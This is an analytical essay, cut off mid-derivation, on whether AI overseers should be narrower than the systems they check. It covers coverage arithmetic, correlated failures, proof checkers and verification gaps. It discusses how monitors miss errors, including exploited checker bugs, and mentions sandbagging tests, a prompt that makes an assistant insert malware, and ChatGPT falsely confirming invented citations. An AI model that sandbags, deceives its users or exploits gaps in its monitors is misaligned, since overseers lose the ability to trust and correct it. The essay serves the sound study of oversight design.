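# Must an effective AI overseer be narrower than the system it checks?

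## The claim that a checker should be narrow

An AI overseer is an arrangement for deciding what happens to an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. Overseers are needed because a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can still be false. People use these models to draft contracts and medical assessments and to write software. Some models also run as agents, taking actions such as sending messages or changing files with little human involvement.

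Some engineers and researchers hold that a good AI overseer should be narrower than the system it checks, though others disagree. "Narrower" has several senses, the plainest being that the overseer can judge fewer kinds of things than the system can produce. It answers a few questions very reliably, while the system attempts almost anything.

### What an overseer does

The simplest overseer accepts or rejects an output, and a rejected output may go back for correction. Others return a score, such as the probability that a claim is true, and leave a person or a rule to act on it. Developers can also use the verdicts to train the model to produce more of whatever scored well. A wrong verdict does more harm in training because it teaches the model to repeat the error, while in everyday use it lets one error through.

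Most overseers have parts. A *checker* is a part that gives a verdict on a particular kind of question about the output of another system, the *checked system*. If the checked system is a language model that drafts legal briefs, one checker might look up every cited case in a database of court decisions, another might compare the filing date with the court's deadline, and a human lawyer might read the whole brief at the end. The overseer consists of all three, so an overseer built from narrow checkers need not be narrow itself.

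A checker's *scope* is the set of questions it can answer. The scope of the case lookup is only whether a cited case exists. If the brief cites a real case but misstates what the court decided, the lookup will correctly pass the citation, because the case exists.

*Coverage* is the share of the checked system's serious errors that fall within a checker's scope. If 40 of every 100 serious errors in these briefs are citations of nonexistent cases, the lookup has a coverage of 40%. (What counts as serious depends on who relies on the brief, so two people can arrive at different figures for the same checker.) The *catch rate* is the share of all serious errors that the checker detects, inside its scope or outside it:

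catch rate = coverage × detection rate within scope

Two terms borrowed from logic are useful here. On the questions in its scope, a checker is *sound* if it never accepts a bad output and *complete* if it never rejects a good one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Neither property covers questions outside the scope. A sound checker has a detection rate of 100%, so its catch rate equals its coverage, and with 10% coverage it misses 90% of serious errors.

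### How a more reliable checker can catch less

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system makes 100 serious errors in a month. A narrow checker has 50 of these errors in its scope and detects 98% of them, so it catches 49. A broad checker has all 100 in its scope but detects only 70%, so it catches 70.

The narrow checker is much better on the errors it covers. It misses one of those 50, while the broad checker would miss about 15 of them if its 70% catch rate is the same for all kinds of error. But the narrow checker misses 51 errors in total, compared with 30 for the broad one.

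To come out ahead, the narrow checker needs coverage above about 71%, because its catch rate is its coverage times 0.98, and that has to exceed 0.70. More reliability would hardly help. Raising its detection rate from 98% to 100% would catch one more error a month, while bringing ten more errors into scope would catch almost ten more. An engineer who reports that a checker is "98% accurate" has given only its detection rate, which in this example is less informative than its coverage.

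Coverage also depends on which errors the checked system makes, so it can change even if the checker does not. Suppose the developers train the system against the narrow checker's verdicts, and the training removes 40 of the 50 errors in scope and none of the others. Of the 60 errors that remain, 10 are in scope, so coverage has dropped from 50% to about 17%. The system now needs fewer rejections, but the number of errors that get past the checker and reach users has only fallen from 51 to about 50, because the checker would have stopped nearly all the errors that training removed.

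Narrowing the system's job can raise coverage without widening the checker. If the legal model may output only a list of case citations, the lookup covers a much larger share of what can go wrong, but the system does less. An overseer faces a milder version of the same choice whenever an output falls outside every checker's scope. It can let the output through and accept the model's own error rate on such outputs, or it can hold the output for a person, whom somebody has to pay.

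### Who makes the claim

Charles Yeomans, chief executive and co-founder of the technology company Atombeam, states the view directly in RTInsights' *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn’t. Should It?* (2026). He starts by comparing AI with other dangerous work. Pilots have air traffic control, banks have risk officers who do not report to the traders, and nuclear plants have separate monitoring systems that can shut down the reactor. He argues that language models have no such supervisor, because people who check them at all usually use another language model.

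Much of his evidence comes from the courts. A researcher at HEC Paris, a business school, keeps a database of court cases in which someone filed material that an AI system had made up, and in spring 2026 it passed 1,700 entries. In the first of these cases to end in a sanction, the lawyer had grown suspicious and asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real, and ChatGPT replied that they were, though it had made them up.

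Yeomans argues that a proper overseer cannot be another language model, because two models trained on largely the same text will make the same mistakes, and their agreement will show only that they learned from similar data. The overseer needs its own record of what is true, and the authority to withhold an answer rather than send the question back to the same model. It should keep learning on the devices where the work happens, and it should give reasons that an investigator can follow after a failure. Yeomans deliberately leaves size off this list of requirements. The overseer he describes decides only whether a claim is grounded, whether it matches what is already established, and whether it should pass. It could not do the language model's job. If it could, he reasons, it would by definition share the model's architecture and therefore its failures. He concludes that the overseer is useful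 because it differs from the model, and that "the difference is also what makes it narrow".

That last step is too quick, because what a system can do is separate from how it is built. A human lawyer and ChatGPT can both draft a contract without sharing an architecture. One of Yeomans's examples in RTInsights even counts against the need for narrowness, since the second attending, a senior doctor who checks the surgeon, can be just as broad as the surgeon. If that check works, it works because a separate person looks at the case, not because that person is narrow. Yeomans also cites the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, whose use was associated with a fall in deaths of nearly half across eight hospitals. The checklist is about as narrow as a check can be, but the surgical team runs through it themselves, so it is hardly independent. Neither independence nor narrowness requires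 the other, and much of Yeomans's case for a narrow overseer supports only an independent one.

He also gives no figure for the share of serious errors a narrow checker would cover. Invented citations are easy for such a checker to catch, because a lookup can settle whether a decision exists. But Yeomans remarks that these failures are the ones that happened to occur in front of a judge, and that the interesting question is how often models fail where no judge is watching. If so, the court database is a poor guide to the share a lookup would cover.

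Diogo Almeida, a researcher who worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, offers a more modest and more practical version of the idea. He now runs TypeSafe, which sells a "decision model" called Jev that returns choices, scores and probabilities for other software to act on. He explained its design in an interview on the podcast Latent Space, which appears in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *Codex和Claude Code都跑偏了，前OpenAI研究员称Jev出现前AI世界是个悲剧*. Almeida advises developers to cut a complicated task into the smallest pieces that a model can judge separately, test each piece by itself, and set a threshold for each. The software proceeds above the threshold. Where the model is not good enough, a person takes over or the developer does not deploy that step. Checking other models' calls and outputs is one of four uses he recommends.

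His reasons concern what makes models unreliable judges. Developers usually train chat models on human approval, and Almeida thinks that this pushes them towards safe, common answers and damages their calibration. (A calibrated model that gives many claims a 90% probability is right about 90% of them.) A threshold is useful only if the probabilities behind it are calibrated, so he trains for calibration directly. He also wants a verdict to stay the same when someone adds irrelevant characters to the input. He recommends narrowing the question that a developer asks the model at each step, which doesn't imply that an overseer itself has to be narrow. He says that Jev's abilities go well beyond decisions. Other firms are building similar products. *Decisions, Microsoft-Decision-1, Decisions*, from the developers' podcast Merge Conflict, covers one from Microsoft and presents small, specially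 trained models as a way to achieve robustness.

Alex Atallah of OpenRouter makes a broader case for specialisation. The venture capital firm a16z presents his conversation with Amjad Masad, the founder of the coding company Replit, as a discussion of why many specialised models may come to do the work people now expect from one general model. In oversight, one specialised model might monitor an agent's payments and another its code. But this is a forecast about how work will be divided, and it doesn't settle whether a checker should be narrow, because a general model could just as well check many specialised ones.

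All three men have a commercial interest in the answer. OpenRouter is a marketplace for models, so it benefits when there are many of them. According to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which made it a winning investment for a16z, the host of the conversation. a16z also led an investment in Almeida's TypeSafe. Yeomans argues that the large AI laboratories have the opposite interest, because they earn their money from fluent answers and an overseer that sometimes refuses to answer makes the product look worse. Both observations are fair, and they are reasons to look for measurements, but the three men's statements of the view contain almost none.

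### The argument in four premises

Put together from these statements and made explicit, the case for a narrow overseer goes like this:

1. Engineers can make a narrow checker more reliable on its own questions than a broad one.
2. Checking an output takes less ability than producing it.
3. A checker as broad as the checked system shares that system's failures.
4. The narrow checker's scope includes the errors that matter.

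Therefore a narrow overseer works, or works better than a broad one.

The 98% in the arithmetic above comes from the premise about reliability. The premise about ability explains how such a limited device could reach that figure. Yeomans illustrates this with an air traffic controller, who cannot land the plane better than the pilot but can still keep the pilot off the wrong runway.

Shared failures lower the broad checker's 70%, and the effect can be large. If the broad checker misses so many of the system's own mistakes that it catches only 45 errors in 100, the narrow checker needs coverage of just 46% to catch more, and it has 50% in the example. Shared failures of this kind are called correlated errors, which means that two systems go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict. The lawyer's exchange with ChatGPT is an extreme instance because the checker and the checked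 system were the same model. The size of the effect between two different models has to be measured, and it could differ from pair to pair.

The argument fails without the remaining premise, which is about coverage. The other three could all be true of a checker whose scope includes only one in twenty serious errors. Yeomans and Almeida also give the coverage premise the least support. By advising that hard cases be sent to people, Almeida in effect admits that a narrow checker's coverage is limited.

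*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) gives some idea of the limits of narrow checking. Jake Taylor set up the US government's centre for AI standards and now heads the company Axiomatic AI. He points to ten open problems that an OpenAI model solved with computer-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes. But he finds that the means of checking lag behind in engineering, biotechnology and defence, and he thinks the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check is growing. He wants public evaluations to report what a system does reliably, where it fails, and how much remains unmeasured. The last of these is close to a measure of coverage, and it is the figure a buyer of a narrow checker would need most.

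### Can, should and must

Suppose that all four premises are true. What follows depends on which verb goes into the conclusion.

To show that a narrow overseer *can* be effective, one example is enough: a narrow checker whose catch rate on some system is high enough for the purpose. The premises about reliability and coverage alone establish this for at least some tasks. Mathematics with machine-checkable proofs seems to be one, provided that the statement proved is the one people cared about.

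The claim that an overseer *should* be narrow compares narrow checkers with the alternatives, so it also needs facts about those alternatives. The premise about shared failures supplies some, but one alternative is to use both kinds of checker. In the first example, using both catches between 70 and 100 errors, depending on how far their catches overlap. If their misses are unrelated, and the broad checker does equally well inside and outside the narrow one's scope, the pair catches about 85. That is more than either catches alone, though the pair costs more and rejects more good outputs. So even strong evidence for narrow checkers may justify adding one to the overseer without justifying the removal of the broad one.

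The claim that an overseer *must* be narrow is much stronger, because it means that no overseer as broad as the system it checks could be effective. The four premises support only the converse, that a narrow overseer will be effective. To support the stronger claim, the premise about shared failures would have to hold without exception, so that no broad checker could fail differently enough from the checked system, whatever its design, training data or maker. A single broad checker with a good catch rate would refute that. Yeomans does write that the overseer cannot be another language model. He extends this to every broad overseer by assuming that equal ability implies equal architecture, but the human lawyer is already a counterexample to that assumption.

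The opposing view is that an overseer must be at least as capable as the system it checks, because it can reject only what it is able to recognise as wrong.

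## What "narrower" can mean

An AI overseer could be both narrow and capable, as some chess programs are. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose a scale for AI progress that grades performance (how well a system does a task compared with skilled people) separately from generality (how many tasks it does at a given standard). On their scale, the chess engine Stockfish is narrow and superhuman, while the ChatGPT of 2023 is general and roughly at the level of an unskilled person. Whether Stockfish is "narrower" than ChatGPT depends on which of at least five meanings the word has in arguments about oversight.

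### Five senses of the word

Each sense compares a checker with a particular checked system.

A checker is *narrower in subject* if it can answer questions on only some of the subjects the checked system covers. How many subjects it can handle depends on how good the answers must be, since a language model that gives passable answers on every subject may give expert answers on only a few.

A checker is *narrower in output* if it can return only a verdict, such as yes, no or a score, while the system it checks can write or do many things. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a plan from Transluce, a research group that builds tools for examining AI systems, includes code that sends a reply and a question to a language model and receives only a number. The code can call Qwen3-32B, a small model, or Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable one, and the output is equally narrow with either.

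A checker is *simple* if people can inspect its workings or prove that it does what they want. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives an example from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was entirely correct, so the requirement was only that it fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The backup system was hard-wired, did much less, and was simple enough that it might have been possible to claim it had no design faults.

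A checker is *less capable* than the system it checks if it would do that system's job worse. Capability here has to be defined relative to a particular job. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a formal measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. A chess engine would presumably score badly on that measure but still beat nearly everything at chess, so an overall ranking is little help in choosing a judge of chess moves.

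Finally, a checker is *passive* if it has no goals beyond giving its verdict and no power to do anything else. A passive system can still be broad, as Scientist AI is meant to be. This proposed system would explain and predict without goals of its own. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise separates narrow AI, trained for one family of tasks, from "tool AI", which may include general-purpose abilities as long as people keep guaranteed control of it. The backup at Sizewell is very simple but not passive, because it can shut down a reactor. Any checker whose rejection automatically blocks an output has a little of this power, and mistaken rejections can do harm. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists overzealous guards among the ways a safety monitor can make the wider system unsafe.

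### Independence is a separate property

A checker is *independent* of the system it checks if it is no more likely to misjudge a case the system got wrong than one the system got right. People often describe this loosely as the two failing on different cases. Independence depends on how the two systems' errors are related, so it can't be established by describing the checker alone.

Building two systems separately does not guarantee that they fail independently either, because some cases are hard for any system. Suppose one case in 100 is hard, and each of two systems gets a tenth of the hard cases wrong and none of the easy ones. Each then fails on one case in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one case in a million. But even if difficulty is the only thing connecting their failures, both fail on a hundredth of the hard cases. That is one case in 10,000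 overall, 100 times as often as if they were independent. Littlewood and Rushby say this variation in difficulty is why engineers cannot simply multiply two failure rates.

Narrowness in subject doesn't remove the problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 AI-written programs that all did one small job, computing a missile-launch decision, and two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected by chance. (Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, so imperfect independence is worth having.)

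Simple checkers can also fail on the same case. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and its users often run several small checkers on one proof. Joachim Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the hope is that a bug in one checker will not be in another. In July 2026, two separately written checkers accepted the same false proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces this in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* to two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The proof exploited both bugs with an expression that Lean's own checker never inspected and that an outdated version of the other checker accepted. Errors that are unrelated on ordinary cases can still coincide on a case that a person or an AI system has searched for.

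The sharing can also be hidden. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue in which two separate calculations imported the same table of constants, so they could never disagree about a status code, even a wrong one. Only checks against the source's own documentation revealed the errors.

Engineers who certify autonomous vehicles and aircraft treat these properties separately. For a guard that is too complex, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends using a simpler guard and limiting where the system operates. For a guard that is not independent enough, it recommends using different input data or a different computer. Trying to improve one property can even worsen the other. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a critique of Lean's design, Lawrence Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's core program, where the bug was, contains so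 much because Lean stores whole proofs for a second checker to examine.

There is one route from simplicity to something almost as good as independence, and it is probably the best argument for simple checkers. Suppose that either of two systems can stop an accident, and that B is so simple that it may contain no critical fault at all. If B has no fault, it never fails, and the pair is safe whatever A does. So the pair can fail only if B has a fault and A also fails on the case at hand. Whether B has a fault does not vary from case to case, so hard cases can't tie the two events together. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

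chance that both fail ≤ (chance that A fails on a random case) × (chance that B has a fault)

If A fails once in 1,000 cases and B has a 1 in 100 chance of having a fault, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 cases. This result assumes that both probabilities are known, but in practice an assessor's doubts about one may be linked to doubts about the other. It also covers only the failures that B exists to prevent, and it requires a B that could plausibly have no faults. Hardly anyone would claim that of a language model, even a small one.

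### Five checkers compared

In the table, the system being checked is a frontier language model, one of the most capable available. The table compares five possible checkers with it on each of the five senses of "narrower", and then on independence.

| Checker | Narrower in subject | Narrower in output | Simple | Less capable at the job it checks | Passive | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
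| Proof checker | Yes, but it covers much of mathematics | Yes | Yes, or formally verified | Yes, it only checks proofs | Yes | Probably, though bugs can be found and exploited |
| Chess engine judging the model's moves | Yes | Yes, if it only scores | No | No, far more capable | Yes | Probably |
| Small general language model | No | Only if restricted | No | Yes | Depends on its training and tools | Has to be measured |
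| Frontier model restricted to yes or no | No | Yes | No | No | Not guaranteed | Has to be measured, and doubtful for a copy of the same model |
| Human specialist | Yes | No | No | Depends on the field | No | Depends on the person's sources and tools |

A proof checker is narrow in all five senses, which makes it a favourite example but a misleading one, because its success can't show which sense was responsible. It is narrow in subject only in that it checks claims that come with a formal proof, and those claims can come from almost anywhere in mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) lists computer-checked theorems from the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, to Fermat's Last Theorem.

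The chess engine Stockfish is narrower in subject than the language models it checks, but far more capable at chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used it to judge language models on 1,500 positions, which ranged from well-known openings to boards with the pieces scattered at random. Stockfish evaluated each position before and after the model's move, and the move's score was the loss in value, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move got the maximum loss of 1,000. The models also had to give a short justification, but the score ignores it, so a model could give a nonsensical reason for the best move and still have a loss of zero.

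The restricted frontier model, by contrast, is narrow only in its output. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real needed little more than a yes or no, but the answer being short did not make it any safer.

Whether a human specialist is more capable than the AI being checked depends on the field and the date. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed experiments on tasks at which specialists succeeded but unaided non-specialists and the general AI systems of the time failed. On such tasks the specialist is more capable than the AI, though that can change as models improve.

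### Adding subjects one at a time

A checker can be narrower than the system it checks by covering fewer subjects. It might, for example, only judge whether multiplications are right. If it were extended to check whether cited court cases exist, then drug doses, then tax law, until it covered everything the system writes about, would its verdicts on multiplication have to get worse?

A checker that covers a thousand subjects can be exactly as reliable on multiplication as one that covers only multiplication. An engineer can leave the multiplication program unchanged and put a switch in front of it that reads a label on each question and sends multiplications to that program. If whoever asks the question supplies the right label, every multiplication gets the same verdict as before, however many other programs are added.

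Even if this is only a bundle of narrow checkers, calling the whole bundle narrow uses the word to describe how the parts fit together. An overseer can be narrow in that sense and still cover every subject.

Several things could still make the old verdicts worse in practice. The most familiar concern about a bigger checker is that it is harder to inspect, as at Sizewell, but this gives people less reason to trust the verdicts without changing the verdicts themselves. People can also have reasons for trust besides reading the code. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker's own code, though not in the software that compiles and runs it.

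A checker that covers more subjects can also be easier to mislead. Somebody might disguise a question so that the switch sends it to the wrong program. If the subjects share one set of rules, a single contradiction in those rules makes every statement provable. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text, notes that an inconsistent set of axioms proves too much, however good the software is. An axiom added for geometry could contradict the others and so let through a false multiplication. The false Lean proof that claimed to refute the Collatz conjecture is a similar case on a smaller scale. The conjecture concerns only a simple procedure on whole numbers, but the proof got through because of a bug in the handling of a much more elaborate kind of data type. Consistent rules don't cause this harm, and using a separate program with its own rules for each subject keeps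 the harm within that subject.

If the checker is a neural network, training it on new subjects can interfere with what it learned before, because it uses the same weights for every subject. An engineer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the old network for the old questions, but then has to maintain more than one network. Training on one subject can also help with others. Transluce plans to train one model on about 100 oversight tasks at once, with a tenth as much data for each as in its single-task trials. It expects that further training on one of the original tasks will then give better results than the single-task trial did. To preserve old skills during this last stage, it would mix in earlier data and limit how much the model can change. These experiments are still planned, so they don't yet show that breadth helps.

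Budget probably matters most. If it is fixed, each new subject leaves less money and attention for the others. That is a good reason to expect narrow checkers to be more reliable in many cases, but someone with a larger budget, or with training that carries over well between subjects, could avoid this tradeoff.

### Where the argument changes its meaning

The premise that a narrow checker can be more reliable on its own questions uses "narrow" in two senses. It can mean limited in subject, which allows concentrated effort, and Stockfish supports the premise in this sense. It can also mean simple enough for people to verify, a sense in which Stockfish gives the premise no support. A firm that cites nuclear shutdown systems in favour of a small neural network has switched from simplicity to subject, so the assurance those systems provide doesn't apply to the network.

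The claim that checking work takes less ability than producing it is only about capability. If it is true, a less capable checker may be good enough, but this is not a reason to prefer one, since a more capable checker could do the same job.

The premise about shared failures mentions breadth, but it rests on similarities in training data and design, so it is about independence. A frontier model that answers only yes or no could still share all of the checked system's mistakes.

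The coverage premise is hardest to satisfy for a checker that is narrow in subject, because each subject it lacks leaves a set of possible errors unchecked. Restricting a model's output or removing its power to act doesn't reduce what it can judge, although a model with restricted output can no longer explain what was wrong.

Yeomans's argument for a narrow overseer moves from a less capable overseer to an independent one, and then to one that is narrower in subject or output, but none of these properties implies the next. His overseer may also withhold answers, so it isn't passive. Almeida's advice is easier to classify because it narrows only the question and the output, and the developer can make the underlying model as capable as they like.

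### Steinhardt's oversight assistants

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, favours specialised overseers but does not say they should be weak. In the talk *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training "oversight assistants", AI systems meant to understand other AI models and report to people. He argues that such an assistant only has to be better than people at helping them oversee AI, not at everything, and that specialised training data might achieve this before any general system could. He and his colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to describe what makes individual artificial neurons fire, and it did better than GPT-4, which is probably about ten times larger.

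One question Transluce gives an assistant is on which kinds of task a model "sandbags", or deliberately does worse than it can. To test one kind, a program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation. A judge rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program counts this as sandbagging.

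This assistant is barely narrow in the five senses of "narrower". It specialises in one activity, but it has to deal with any subject, because the model under study might sandbag in chemistry or in tax law. It returns programs, explanations and results as well as verdicts. It is far from simple, since Transluce wants to train it on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and to reach roughly 100 billion parameters. It isn't passive, because it designs experiments on the model under study. It is also supposed to be better at oversight than the people it serves. People can inspect its answer by running the program and reading the results.

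Independence is uncertain here too. Transluce points out that its training data can't be wrong, because running a program shows what it really outputs. That is true of the output, but in the sandbagging test the output depends on scores from another language model. If that model scores confident writing as skilled even when it isn't, the assistant will learn to predict those mistaken scores.

Steinhardt's hope that such assistants can be trained at all depends on the premise about ability. Finding a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware into someone's program is hard, but once someone has found one, confirming that the malware is there is comparatively easy.

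## Whether checking is easier than producing

Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching. Someone who tries dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, succeeds on the 23rd attempt. Confirming the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. If everything an AI system produced were like this, a checker could be far less capable than the system and still never accept a wrong answer.

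Some answers take less ability to check than to produce. There are theorems about how little a checker needs when the question is formal. For other questions, the evidence comes mostly from experiments on language models and is more mixed.

### Certificates

A *certificate* is information that lets someone confirm a claim quickly and that nobody could supply if the claim were false. The numbers 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them and get 8,051. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever found the numbers or understand how they were found.

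Some certificates support claims that seem to need an endless search. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, mention optimisation, where a "dual certificate" can establish that a proposed solution is the best one. Suppose a workshop earns £3 on each chair and £2 on each stool. It can make at most four items a day, of which at most two can be chairs. Making two of each earns £10. To see that no other plan earns more, double the limit on items and add the limit on chairs:

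2 × (chairs + stools) + chairs ≤ 2 × 4 + 2 = 10

The left side comes to 3 × chairs + 2 × stools, which is the day's earnings. The certificate is just the two multipliers, 2 and 1, and it proves that no plan earns more.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *P* is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, which would make finding some answers much harder than checking them, but nobody has proved it. A search that looks long may have a shortcut that people have missed. For example, a quick way to factor 8,051 is to notice that it equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

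A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, but "no" answers need not have one. For example, a seating plan proves that wedding guests can sit at ten tables with no two feuding guests together. If no such plan exists, nobody knows a method that gives a short proof of this for every guest list. This matters for oversight because an overseer often has to confirm that something, such as an error or a danger, is absent.

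### Checking by asking questions

In an *interactive proof*, the checker can also ask questions and choose them at random. Suppose a very capable system, the prover, claims that two large networks differ in structure, so that no renaming of the points in one would turn it into the other. The checker can test this claim without comparing the networks itself. It picks one by a secret coin toss, renames its points at random, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ in structure, a capable enough prover can always tell. If they don't, the renamed copy gives no clue and the prover can only guess, so a false claim has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing 20 rounds.

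In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several other computer scientists, proved that this method lets a checker limited to polynomial time verify the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. One such question is whether White can force a win from a given chess position, on a board of any size and with a suitable limit on the number of moves. Any prover, even one built to deceive the checker, has only a tiny chance of getting it to accept a wrong answer.

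This is probably the best theoretical support for using a weak overseer, but the prover may need astronomical computing power to answer the questions, and the claim has to be formal. In the example, both sides work from the same exact description of the two networks. If the networks are supposed to represent friendships in two real towns, the proof doesn't show whether the friendships were recorded correctly.

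### Claims with no short certificate

Suppose an AI agent proposes to move a clinic's records to a new server and delete the old copies, and someone has to confirm that the plan has no harmful effect. One harmful effect would refute this claim. If a technician notices that the pharmacy's software still reads patients' allergies from the old server, a colleague can confirm the problem in minutes. But no comparable fact would confirm that the plan is harmless. In the workshop, two multipliers could rule out every better plan because two limits described everything that mattered. For the clinic, nobody has a list of everything that deleting the records could affect, or an exact definition of harm.

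Checking is easy when the overseer already has an example of the harm, but it usually has to search for one, which may take as much ability as making the plan did. Steinhardt's malware example has the same limitation. A prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware proves that the assistant can misbehave, but there is no similar proof that it never will.

An overseer could reject any plan without a supporting argument, which would shift the work of justifying the plan to the more capable system. This works well for factoring but much less well for the clinic, where a supporting argument isn't proof, because people and machines can write persuasive arguments for false claims.

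Another option is to check a narrower claim instead, for example that the plan deletes no file that any listed program has opened in the past year. A simple program can check that, and formal proofs can establish some such claims for every possible input. The remaining difficulty is that the narrower claim may rule out only a few of the ways the plan could do harm.

### Two measures with one name

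Theorems about NP concern the best possible methods, which a particular language model may not use. Researchers therefore measure a *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a model produces right answers and how well a checker recognises them. Depending on the measure, a large gap can mean that checking works well or that it works badly.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them itself. They took 128 answers to each question, had the model judge each answer, and discarded those it rated poorly. Then

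gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

If 40% of a model's answers are right and 55% of those it keeps are right, the gap is 15 points. A model that filtered at random would have a gap of about zero, and one that tended to discard right answers would have a negative gap. Because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one point, Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible. In the example above, with 40% of answers right, the relative gap is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

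Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, in *Weaver*, measured what selection fails to achieve. They took 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta, to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. For 82.8% of the questions, at least one of the 100 answers was right. When they simply took the most common answer, it was right for 45.5%. Their gap is the difference, 37.3 points:

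gap = share of questions with at least one right answer − share where the selected answer is right

A perfect checker would reduce this gap to zero but make the gap in *Mind the Gap* as large as the answers allowed. Roughly, this gap measures how much better selection could still improve accuracy, while the one in *Mind the Gap* measures how much selection has already improved it. Llama's first answer was right for 42.9% of the questions, and perfect selection would have added 39.9 percentage points. Taking the most common answer added 2.6 of those points and left 37.3.

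The 37.3-point gap probably overstates how much a checker could add. The smallest Llama model in the comparison, with 8 billion parameters, produced at least one right answer for 95.2% of the same questions, compared with 82.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model, though the smaller model is unlikely to know more science. Each question has only four options, so a model whose answers are scattered will eventually give all of them. Once all four appear among the 100 answers, the checker has to answer the original question, so checking is no easier than answering. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems where luck helps less, the larger model's gap was 16.3 points.

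### When a model filters its own answers

The models in *Mind the Gap* date from 2023 and 2024, so its percentages are no longer current. The pattern across tasks is still informative because it doesn't follow the theory very closely.

Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, at least when the board can be of any size. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. A finished grid is correct if it keeps the starting numbers and each row, column and two-by-two block has four different numbers. Even so, only models with at least 70 billion parameters gained much from filtering their answers. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from about 9% to about 26%, but it did nothing for the 7-billion-parameter version, which was right about 2% of the time. Most models gained from filtering on school mathematics problems, where the theoretical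 advantage of checking is less obvious. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku.

A short program with no other abilities could check these grids perfectly. The 7-billion-parameter model lacked a reliable way to carry out a simple procedure, which a narrow checker can supply. This is good evidence for narrow checkers wherever the procedure is known.

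Trivia questions gave nearly the opposite result. Qwen-2 72B answered about 41% of them correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. The explanation in *Mind the Gap* is that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so asking it to check its answer adds little.

In Song and colleagues' tests of different model pairs, filtering helped more when the checker was more capable and less when the answerer was, and a small model checking a large one did not always help. When they trained a model repeatedly on its own filtered answers, the gain from filtering shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also grew less varied, possibly because the model kept discarding right answers that it rarely gave. So developers who train models on a checker's verdicts may get most of the benefit in the first few rounds.

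### Combining weak verifiers

Weaver is a method for choosing between a model's answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used more than 30 verifiers, some of them general language models acting as judges and others reward models trained to score answers. Individually, the verifiers were right between 43% and 62% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Their joint verdict was right 91% of the time when at least 20 of them agreed, and 48% of the time when they split evenly.

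Weaver first converts every verifier's score to a yes or a no, using correct answers for 1% of the data to set the thresholds. It drops verifiers that give the same result too often to be informative. It then estimates how reliable each remaining verifier is from how often the verifiers agree, without using any more correct answers. Finally, it weights their votes by reliability to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.

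It may seem impossible to learn a verifier's accuracy from agreement alone, but a simplified case shows how this works. Suppose three verifiers make unrelated mistakes, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Call a verifier's accuracy minus its error rate its "edge", so that one with 80% accuracy has an edge of 0.6. For any two verifiers,

share of cases where they agree − share where they disagree = edge of one × edge of the other

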